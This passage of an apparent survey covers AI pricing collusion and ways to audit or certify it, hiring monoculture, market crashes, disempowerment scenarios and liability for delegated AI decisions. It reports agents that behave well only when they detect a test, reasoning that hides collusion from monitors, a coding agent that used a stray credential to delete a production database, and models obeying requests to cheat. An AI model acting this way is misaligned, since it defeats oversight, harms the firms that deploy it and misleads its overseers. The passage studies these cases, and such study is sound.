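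The evidence that software colludes better than people is incomplete. German margins rose only where every station in a small market had adopted the software, which suggests that the software colluded where the stations' managers had not. But in Normann and colleagues' two-shop game, people who set their own prices ended up charging more than those who could use an algorithm. Any advantage software has is probably greater with more sellers. Huck, Normann and Oechssler reported in 2004 that pairs of people sometimes colluded in laboratory markets but groups of four did not. Four of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners still captured 56% of the possible gain from collusion. The two experiments used different markets, so the comparison is rough.

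### Banning certain pricing rules

In 2018 Harrington proposed making some pricing algorithms illegal in themselves. People who collude tacitly keep their strategy in their heads, so courts have to rely on evidence of communication instead. An algorithm's strategy is in its code, which an investigator can examine.

Harrington proposes that researchers first let algorithms compete in simulated markets and record which ones reach high prices. They would then look for features that these algorithms share and competitive ones lack, such as a rule that punishes undercutting. Finally, they would check whether prices fall when the algorithms cannot use those features. Regulators would ban a feature only if it is much more common among algorithms that collude than among those that compete. An investigator could check for a banned feature by reading the code or by feeding in invented prices and watching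 the response.

The rule in Normann and colleagues' experiment, which punished any undercutting, would be easy to challenge. A rule that matches a rival's price cut is harder to judge, because a firm might adopt it just to keep its customers. Reading the code also works better for some systems than others. An investigator can print out a Q-learner's response to all 225 price combinations, but a language model has no such table, and changing one sentence in its prompt may change its response.

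### Auditing a seller's own data

Hartline, Long and Zhang suggested in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) that regulators check a seller's records instead of its code. The auditor groups the records by the price the seller charged. For each price, the auditor works out how much more the seller could have earned in those rounds by charging a different one, with rivals' prices unchanged. The average missed profit is called the seller's calibrated regret. A seller that competes well should miss little profit, so its regret should shrink toward zero as it learns.

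Suppose one of the two shops charges 4 but tries 3 on one randomly chosen day in every 20. It earns 120 on ordinary days and 180 on test days. It fails the audit because its records show that it keeps charging 4 when it could earn 60 more a day by charging 3. A shop that charges 2 passes because it could not earn more at any other price.

Some sellers never test other prices. In a follow-up, Hartline, Wang and Zhang have the auditor assume the largest missed profit that the data allow, which gives sellers a reason to collect evidence in their favor. This rule could also correct the error of the two programs that settled on 4 as the best price because they ran their tests in the same weeks. To pass the audit, each program would have to test prices at different times from the other, and its results would then show that undercutting raises profit.

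The table applies the audit, and a ban on punishment rules, to markets described earlier.

| Seller | Profit missed per round | Ban on punishment | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either shop charging 2 | 0 | Complies | Passes |
| Either shop charging 4 and punishing undercutting | 60 | Violates | Fails |
| Shop charging $3.99 against a rival with random prices | 0 | Complies | Passes |
| That rival, charging $4.00 or $1.99 | About $191 | Complies | Fails |
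| Fast firm charging 5 | 0 | Complies | Passes |
| Slow firm charging 6 | 22.5 | Complies | Fails |

The audit catches high prices that a ban on punishment would miss. But the slow firm would fail the audit for sensibly choosing not to charge 4.5, which would earn it 22.5 more only if the fast firm didn't react. The fast firm would pass, even though its speed causes the problem.

Sellers can also cheat by overstating their costs. If a shop claimed that each unit cost it 2, selling 30 units at 4 and selling 60 units at 3 would both appear to earn a profit of 60, and the shop would pass the audit. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge the problem and suggest that courts limit sellers to costs that are reasonable for their industry. That would require evidence about costs, which the audit was partly meant to avoid.

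### Testing agents before they set prices

Investigators can read the prompts given to language models, and Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, propose that firms disclose them. They had two agents based on Google's Gemini choose how much of two products to make. When instructed to dominate the market, the agents took five rounds to partly specialize. When given neutral instructions about efficiency, they divided the products between them in two rounds. The experiment was small, and specialization can be efficient. The result also weakens the case for disclosure, since an investigator reading the second prompt would have found nothing suspicious. Jain and Kiran also propose that firms test different prompts in simulations before using them, which avoids this problem.

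Riemer and colleagues would make such tests compulsory. They put two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model in the market Calvano and colleagues had used, with prices starting near the competitive level of 1.47. The price averaged 1.67 over 300 periods. When the researchers told the agents to avoid collusion, the price rose to 1.90 and profits fell. The same kind of instruction worked better with GPT-5.4.

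They also tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals collusion. By directly adjusting the model's internal activity, they raised its profits from almost the competitive level to 78% of the way to the monopoly level. A second model that read the reasoning estimated the chance of collusion at 32 to 34% throughout, and none of the seven models they tried as judges detected the change. Reasoning can therefore look innocent while prices are high, but the test doesn't measure how often this happens in unmodified models. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4's written plans did affect its prices.

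Under one proposal, a pricing agent would have to pass secret tests that change often to be certified. Examiners would judge it by its prices and profits, not its stated intentions. It would have to price close to the competitive level, so it couldn't pass by charging irrationally high prices that earn little. It would be tested against copies of itself and against opponents known to collude or compete. The certificate would apply to one prompt template, and further training or extra instructions would void it.

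An agent might still recognize a test and behave well only during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Riemer and colleagues suggest checking the model's internal activity for signs of this recognition, since its answers may not reveal it. The risk is real for current models. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 behaved much better when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

Examiners would also have to decide how much one certificate covers. A narrow one, for a single product and region, would be more reliable, but a retailer that sells thousands of products and often rewrites its prompts would constantly need new tests. A broad one would be cheaper, but examiners would have to assume that an agent that competes in a few simulated markets will also compete in markets they haven't simulated.

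## When many firms' systems react alike or too fast

Software can harm a market without raising prices. When many firms rely on the same model, data or vendor, which researchers call monoculture, their mistakes tend to coincide. A small disturbance can also grow large before anyone understands it if the firms' systems respond to one another within seconds. Researchers have developed the theory of shared mistakes mostly for hiring, while the best records of fast reactions come from finance.

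### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can have its own reviewer rank the applicants, or use an algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The algorithm is more accurate than any single reviewer. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

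To see what can go wrong, suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants. The best applicant is worth 100 to whichever firm hires her, the second is worth 20, and the third is worth nothing. A reviewer always ranks the second above the third, but half the time ranks the best applicant last. The algorithm makes this mistake only 30% of the time.

| Ranking method | Average value to each firm | Total | Chance that someone hires the best applicant |
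|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 47.5 and 47.5 | 95 | 75% |
| One uses the algorithm, one a reviewer | 60.5 (algorithm) and 44.5 (reviewer) | 105 | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45 and 45 | 90 | 70% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. It gets 60.5 instead of 47.5 if the rival uses a reviewer, and 45 instead of 44.5 if the rival uses the algorithm. But when both use the algorithm, each gets 45, which is less than the 47.5 each got when both used reviewers. Two separate reviewers both overlook the best applicant 25% of the time, while with the shared algorithm, both firms overlook her 30% of the time.

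Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the top applicant, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. A firm that hires second would then rather use an independent ranking than hire the second choice on its rival's list. Second, a firm must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

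The calculated losses are small. In one case with three applicants, the shared algorithm reduced the total value of the hires by about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm got about 0.551 instead of 0.552. Some standard models of ranking do not meet the conditions. A much better algorithm also removes the problem. In the example above, both firms would gain from an algorithm that overlooked the best applicant less than 25% of the time.

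Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less harmful than many scholars fear. They cite a proof that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible total, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a limit on the loss and finds no grave risk in the markets it models. A guarantee of half is not very reassuring by itself. It also cannot cover cases in which a bad hire costs a firm more than the hire brings in, since the total can then turn negative, as Kleinberg and Raghavan show.

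Another worry is that an applicant rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, whichever algorithms the firms use. That is true of the total, but it doesn't help someone whom every employer's software ranks last for the same bad reason. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that shared vendors could shut some people out of the labor market altogether, and notes that there is little research on how hiring algorithms affect applicants.

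Hedden and Raghavan are more concerned that a shared system will stop exploring. If it keeps recommending candidates who already look good, nobody finds out which others it underrated. An industry can get stuck with familiar business models in the same way.

Using different vendors may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Another possible remedy is to average all the firms' independent estimates into a single ranking. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, this picked better candidates than either separate rankings or an ordinary shared one. But competing firms would have to pay for separate assessments and share them.

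### The week similar funds lost money together

Quantitative hedge funds had a similar problem in August 2007. These funds use statistical models to buy shares that look cheap and bet against shares that look expensive, and many of them had built similar portfolios.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, argue that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, possibly because a lender demanded more cash. Their selling lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned. They also had to buy shares to close their bets against them, which raised the prices of shares that similar funds were betting against. Those similar funds lost money on both sides and had to cut their own positions, which moved prices further.

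Khandani and Lo tested this idea by simulating a simple strategy of buying recent losers and betting against recent winners. It lost 1.2%, 2.8% and 2.9% on three consecutive days, then gained 5.9% on Friday, August 10. Funds magnify such returns by borrowing. A fund that held $8 of positions for every $1 of its own money would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. If it had been able to keep trading through Friday, it would have been down only about 7%.

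Khandani and Lo later used records of individual trades to date the main wave of selling to the morning of August 6, after a smaller one on August 1. They also found signs that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell began to pull back on August 8. The evidence is indirect because funds keep their positions secret. For the same reason, a fund's model could not include how many rivals owned the same shares, although that number determined how much the fund could lose.

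### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The flash crash took minutes, whereas the 2007 losses had taken days. It began in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the afternoon in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

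| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of these contracts, start selling too, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's safeguard stops E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which the price begins to recover |
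| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many automated traders withdraw from individual shares, and over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |

Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were ones nobody had expected anyone to accept. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:00, and the exchanges canceled the most extreme trades.

The mutual fund group's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600, even though no new buyers had arrived. Volume was a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb, and the proxy failed when the traders' software reacted to the program's selling.

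CME, the exchange that runs the E-Mini market, disputed the emphasis on this program. In a statement quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and under 9% of the volume while the program was selling. But if much of that volume came from traders passing the same contracts around, even a small share of it could be more than real buyers wanted. Other sellers also contributed. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-Mini market with large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash.

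### What trading halts can do

A halt stops trades for a set time so that people can check whether news explains the price and buyers can return. After the flash crash, American exchanges began to pause trading in a share if its price moved 10% within five minutes. An official advisory committee recommended extending the pauses to all but the least traded shares, according to WatersTechnology's *13 Steps to Avoid the Next Flash Crash*. A later system blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds.

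The five-second pause in 2010 is the best-known success, although nobody knows what would have happened without it. Later pauses have had mixed results. On August 24, 2015, American shares opened sharply lower, and the new rules caused nearly 1,300 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund's value depends on the shares it owns, so when those shares stopped trading, the fund became harder to price.

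In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, and their selling can trigger it. China's economic news was also bad that week, so the rule was not the only cause of the falls. Halts probably work best when trading itself has caused the fall, as in 2010, and less well when people have lasting reasons to sell.

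### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A firm's software can also do great damage even if its rivals don't react. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned this function on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that signaled to the old function that an order was complete, and had never retested the function.

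When the market opened, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending out pieces of them. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Knight had chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, its system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. While looking for the fault, employees removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run the old function too.

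Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets (SEC, 2013). Knight could have prevented most of the loss on its own by linking the account's limit to an automatic shutdown, whereas no fund in 2007 could have stopped the other funds from selling.

### Algorithms that learn to trade

The programs in these episodes followed rules that people had written. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which the traders were algorithms that learned how much to trade through Q-learning. The algorithms had private information about what an asset was worth. They earned profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating.

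The profits come from trading cautiously. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3.3 units, the price rises to about $106.70, and each earns about $11.10. If each buys only 2.5 units, the price stops at $105 and each earns $12.50. The price then reflects only half of what the traders know, instead of two thirds. Investors and companies use share prices to decide where to invest, so less informative prices can harm people who never trade with the algorithms.

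Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms. In one, the algorithms learn price-trigger strategies, in which they trade cautiously until the price moves in a way that suggests a rival has traded too much, and then all trade aggressively for a while. This works only when there is little random trading, because otherwise the algorithms cannot distinguish a rival's excess trading from random price moves. The strategy also requires many investors who pay little attention to the information in prices.

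In other conditions, the algorithms stop trading aggressively because of bad luck. A large trade that coincides with a random price swing can lose a lot, and the algorithm then lowers its estimate of how profitable large trades are and stops making them. Good luck has a less lasting effect, because the algorithm repeats a large trade that did well by luck and soon corrects its estimate. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning bias. It resembles the failed learning that some economists see in pricing algorithms, and it does not depend on punishing anyone.

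In another version of the paper, Dou and colleagues attribute the harm to both artificial intelligence and artificial stupidity. They also find that it can become harder to trade without moving the price.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which usually means a secret agreement. The objection is fair for over-pruning, but price-trigger strategies fit Harrington's definition because they reward restraint and punish a lack of it. The Wharton paper's results come from a simulated market, so they do not show how often real trading systems behave like this.

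### What financial regulators fear

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many banks used the same flawed AI model, they could all misjudge the same risk and lend too much to the same borrowers. It also warned that trading systems built on similar models could sell at the same time during a crisis. A system might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

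The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the world's largest economies, published a report on monitoring AI in October 2025. The Board treated dependence on a few suppliers of models, chips and cloud computing as a central concern, and found that most authorities were still at an early stage of tracking it.

These are warnings, not accounts of harm that AI models have already caused. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that a third of financial firms' uses of AI came from outside suppliers, and that the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of those the firms named. Those figures support the concern about vendors. But only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions, which suggests that language models were not yet in a position to cause a flash crash. Firms may have delegated more since then.

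Dependence on one vendor has already caused harm in ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The computers failed together because they had installed the same update, regardless of whether CrowdStrike's customers made similar decisions.

### An economy that no longer needs people

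The broadest claim about delegation is that firms run by AI could drift from human interests even if no single system fails. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrates this claim with a story about a "production web".

In the story, companies buy software that helps managers make profitable decisions, and managers soon let it do most of their work. Firms that refuse fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and energy trade increasingly with one another because people slow down their deals. Courts see no harm because the firms sell people plenty of cheap goods, and regulators cannot follow what the firms are doing. People realize that the firms are pursuing growth for its own sake only after coming to depend on them too much to shut them down. The firms eventually use up resources that people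 need to survive.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, firms automate engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate too. They all end the same way because competition rewards whichever firm removes the next human delay. Critch therefore argues that fixing or shutting down one company's system would not be enough.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to culture and government. It argues that the economy, culture and government serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because all three need human work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labor. If AI replaced that labor, most households would lose the income that gives firms a reason to serve them. Governments that relied on taxes from AI companies would also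 have less reason to listen to citizens, and rich companies could press for laws that speed up the change.

People could lose influence this way while getting richer. Suppose household spending is 70% of an economy and grows by 2% a year, while all other spending, including what automated firms invest, grows by 20%. After ten years, households would be spending 22% more, but their share of the economy would have fallen to about 31%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because automated firms outbid them for land and energy.

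#### Whether owners, customers and the law would prevent it

Software that really served a company's owners could trade as fast as any rival and still pay them the profits. On this view, the production web does require an ordinary failure, in which the systems do not do what their owners want. Critch's own story supports this reading, since in it the firms' true objectives are a by-product of training that nobody fully understands.

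A defender of the story can answer that competition would weaken owners' control one step at a time. Suppose a board that reviews its software's decisions every week loses deals to a board that reviews them once a year. Each board then has a reason to review less, even if all of them would prefer that everyone reviewed more. The two firms that bought the hiring algorithm were in the same position. The strength of this pressure depends on how much oversight costs. If reviewing decisions reduced profits by 1%, most firms could afford it, but if it halved the number of deals, few could. And even if the software served owners perfectly, that would do little for people who live on wages and own no shares.

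Customers are a weaker safeguard than owners. Firms invest today mostly because they expect someone, usually a person, to buy the eventual product. But a firm whose software pursues growth for its own sake could keep buying machines from other such firms, and customers have less power to object as their share of spending falls.

The law is probably the strongest safeguard. Companies rely on states to enforce their contracts and protect their property, and states can tax them, break them up or order them to stop. After the flash crash, the exchanges canceled the worst trades within hours. That damage was obvious, but competition authorities that look mainly at harm to consumers might see nothing wrong with firms that sell cheap goods. A country with strict rules might also lose business to one with looser rules, as happens in one of Critch's versions.

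*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumes a lot, because mass unemployment or rising food prices would give voters and governments strong reasons to interrupt AI progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies' political influence to weaken that response, but they do not show that this would happen in time.

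Competitive pressure to automate is real, but the later steps remain speculative. In late 2026 the AI agents that started 15 real companies all lost money, so they were far from sustaining an economy of their own. One early sign would be a steady fall in labor's share of American GDP, which has stayed near 60% for over a century, particularly if consumer spending also fell as a share of the economy. This would not prove the argument, because labor's share can fall for other reasons, and people who owned enough of the automated firms would still have money to spend.

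## Who is responsible for a delegated decision

Software owns nothing, so it can't pay a fine or compensate a customer. When a delegated decision does harm, a court must decide whether the firm that used the software, the developer that built it or the directors who allowed its use should pay.

### The firm that uses the software

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for them up to 90 days after buying a ticket. A page it linked to ruled out applications after the trip, and the airline refused him a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay him 812 Canadian dollars.

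The tribunal in the Air Canada chatbot case held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. It rejected the airline's argument, which it said amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". That phrase is the tribunal's, though commentary such as Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) attributes it to Air Canada. The airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a more careful company might have won.

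A Munich court went further in May 2026, after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has reported a clear violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the court instead held Google directly liable because the overview made claims that appeared in none of the pages it cited. The court also rejected the defense that users should have checked the links. Google planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

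Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault.

### The developer's share

A user in Australia asked an AI agent for a spot in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) says blame for such an act could fall on the maker of the model, the company hosting it, the business that adapted it or the user.

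In August 2026, an American appeals court found that the user of an AI shopping agent, not its developer, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon had sued the developer, Perplexity, under federal and Californian laws against hacking. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the finding rested on how the agent worked, since Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the user's computer, and only that computer contacted Amazon's. The result might be different for an agent that ran on its developer's servers, and Amazon can still bring other claims, such as breach of its terms of service.

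An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In April 2026 a coding agent there ran into a login problem, found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database. The agent broke written safety rules that PocketOS had given it. But the company had left the credential where the agent could find it, and the cloud platform did not ask anyone to confirm the deletion. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recommends looking separately at what the developer built, what access the deploying company gave and what the user requested.

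American lawyers also disagree about the standard for developers. Negligence makes a developer liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability applies even if it was careful. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts consider AI useful. But one court has treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product, which lets plaintiffs argue that its design was defective, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*.

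Two proposals in Congress would hold developers liable under different conditions. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make them pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers only hacking. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), it would punish operators who knew their agent would recklessly cause damage. Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

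In the European Union, a new directive makes it easier to claim compensation for defective software sold from December 9, 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, so a tenant who paid too much rent or a supplier who lost a contract would have to claim under a different law.

### What directors can delegate

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director of a corporation to be human. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one human director. A Hong Kong investment firm announced in 2014 that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board, but VITAL had no legal standing as a director. A human director can owe duties to the company, testify in court, pay damages and go to prison.

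Directors can still delegate a great deal. Delaware law requires only that a corporation's business run "by or under the direction of" the board, so officers can use software to set prices or order stock. The board itself must vote on a few acts, such as approving a merger agreement. UK directors must exercise independent judgment, and one who approved every recommendation from a program without thinking would probably breach that duty. After a single trader's losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, an English judge ruled that directors who delegate a task must still supervise it and know enough about the business to do so.

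Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. The statute describes an expert as a "person", so advice from an AI agent may not qualify as expert advice, though the agent's report might count as a company record. Directors would more likely be protected if they relied on a report by the finance director that repeated the agent's figures.

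Reliance also has limits. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for approving the company's sale after a 20-minute presentation, without reading the agreement. Delaware then allowed companies to waive directors' liability for carelessness, and most large ones did. Shareholders who want damages from directors now usually have to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

### A price-fixing agent and a board that never looked

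Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent set its prices and instructs it to maximize profit. The agent emails rivals' agents, agrees on minimum prices and reports record profit to the board every quarter. No director has read the agent's instructions or messages. The company is liable for explicit collusion, but it is less clear whether the directors must compensate the company for the fines.

In 1963, Delaware's Supreme Court decided a very similar case involving human agents. Employees of Allis-Chalmers, a maker of electrical equipment, had fixed prices without the board's knowledge. The court cleared the directors, holding that they had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" unless they had grounds for suspicion.

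In the *Caremark* decision of 1996, the judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. The case concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors are liable only if they knowingly fail in their duties, either by setting up no such system at all or by consciously ignoring the one they have. One such claim survived a motion to dismiss in 2019, after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell had killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no regular procedure for discussing food safety, the most important legal risk for a firm that makes only ice cream.

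If the retailer's board never received any report on competition law, shareholders could cite the Blue Bell case, although competition law is less central to a retailer than food safety is to an ice cream maker. If the company had a compliance program that did not cover the agent, a claim against the directors would probably fail, since a poor system does not prove bad faith. The directors would face a serious risk of liability if an auditor had sent them the agent's emails and they had done nothing. Record profit alone is a weak warning sign because profits rise for many lawful reasons.

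Under these rules, directors who read the agent's messages and failed to act would be easier to sue than directors who never asked for them. The executive in charge of pricing might also be open to a lawsuit, because a Delaware court ruled in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers have oversight duties too.

British directors have more reason to check what their systems do. A court can disqualify a director for up to 15 years if the company broke competition law and the director ought to have known. The first director to accept such a ban, in 2016, ran Trod, the poster seller that used repricing software to carry out a cartel on Amazon. But he had contributed to the cartel himself, so the case gives little guidance about a board that never checked.

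If the agent kept prices high without contacting rivals, the directors would probably face no claim, because tacit collusion is generally legal. Directors' duties mainly protect the company and its shareholders, who would have gained from the high prices.

### A company controlled by software alone

Delaware's rule about human directors covers corporations. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC), called members, can agree on almost any way of running it. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 and 2015 that, under existing American law, software could therefore control an LLC, which is a legal person, without becoming one itself. A person would set up an LLC, sign an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, transfer assets to it and then withdraw as its only member.

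Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted this argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and warned that criminals could exploit it. Prison would not deter such a company. Governments also compete to attract company registrations, so a ban in one place might only lead these companies to register elsewhere.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied that Bayern had misread statutes that assume an LLC has members. The model law that many states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Two LLCs might avoid this by owning each other, but a judge could refuse to recognize the arrangement. A company without people would also need a bank and a hosting service, either of which could cut it off.

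Bayern's company is therefore fragile. A sturdier version would keep a human director who signs whatever the software recommends. That director would break the UK's rule that directors must exercise independent judgment, but the company's filings would look normal to an outsider.

### Whether anyone deserves the blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine the usual basis for blame. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it works and can control it. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so neither its programmer nor its user can predict its behavior. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

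The Q-learning algorithms are a good example, because nobody chose their strategy of answering price cuts with price cuts.

The usual reply is that what matters more is that the firm chose to use a learning system, gave it an objective and could have restricted or stopped it. Similarly, a dog's owner may not know which stranger the dog will bite, but is still to blame for letting a dangerous dog run loose. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to build such systems and who answers for them.

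This reply works best when the kind of harm is foreseeable. Experiments have shown since at least 2020 that algorithms set to maximize profit can reach high prices, so a large retailer can no longer call that result a surprise. The reply is weaker for a small shop that buys a finished tool and can't inspect it, where the vendor knows more and deserves more of the blame.

The liability gap is more serious for offenses that require intent. One is spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, as Navinder Sarao did. Wei Jiang notes on CLS Blue Sky Blog that learning algorithms have discovered this tactic in simulations without anyone programming it. Stanciuc reports a warning from law professor Gabriel Weil that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *The FTC says your company's agents are your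 problem*, Zweifel-Keegan writes that American consumer protection law is easier to apply to agents than hacking law is.

Jiang proposes basing liability on the outcome, so that a firm pays for harm its system was likely to cause, whatever anyone intended. This would close the gap in compensation, but it would not establish that anyone deserved blame, which criminal courts usually require before they send someone to prison.

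### How a vague goal invites cheating

Delegation can also change what people ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 Americans report the results of ten die rolls. Participants earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 6 after rolling a 1 earned them five extra cents. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it, instructing it in one of three ways.

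| Who reported the rolls | Participants who chose full honesty |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, with a written rule for each number | About 75% |
| A machine trained on a data set that the participant picked | About 50% |
| A machine with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat with written rules, a participant had to tell the machine explicitly to report a 6 after a 1. The dial let participants ask for profit without stating how the machine would get it. Köbis and colleagues argue that this made it easier for people to cheat and still think of themselves as honest. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did cheated at nearly the same rates.

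The 15% figure may exaggerate the effect of the dial, which had seven settings. Only the most accurate setting counted as honest, so a participant who carelessly left the dial near the middle counted as a partial cheater. Participants also had no more than 60 cents at stake. A manager trying to earn a bonus has a stronger temptation to cheat, but could also lose their job.

Delegating to machines also increased cheating because they followed dishonest instructions more often than people did. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not ask machines for significantly more cheating in the die task than they asked of people. But human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though they earned more by complying. Four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and about 60% in a tax task. Adding an explicit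 ban on false reports to the end of the request reduced cheating the most, while a general reminder about fairness had little effect on most of the models. The newest of the four models came out in 2024, so current models may refuse more often.

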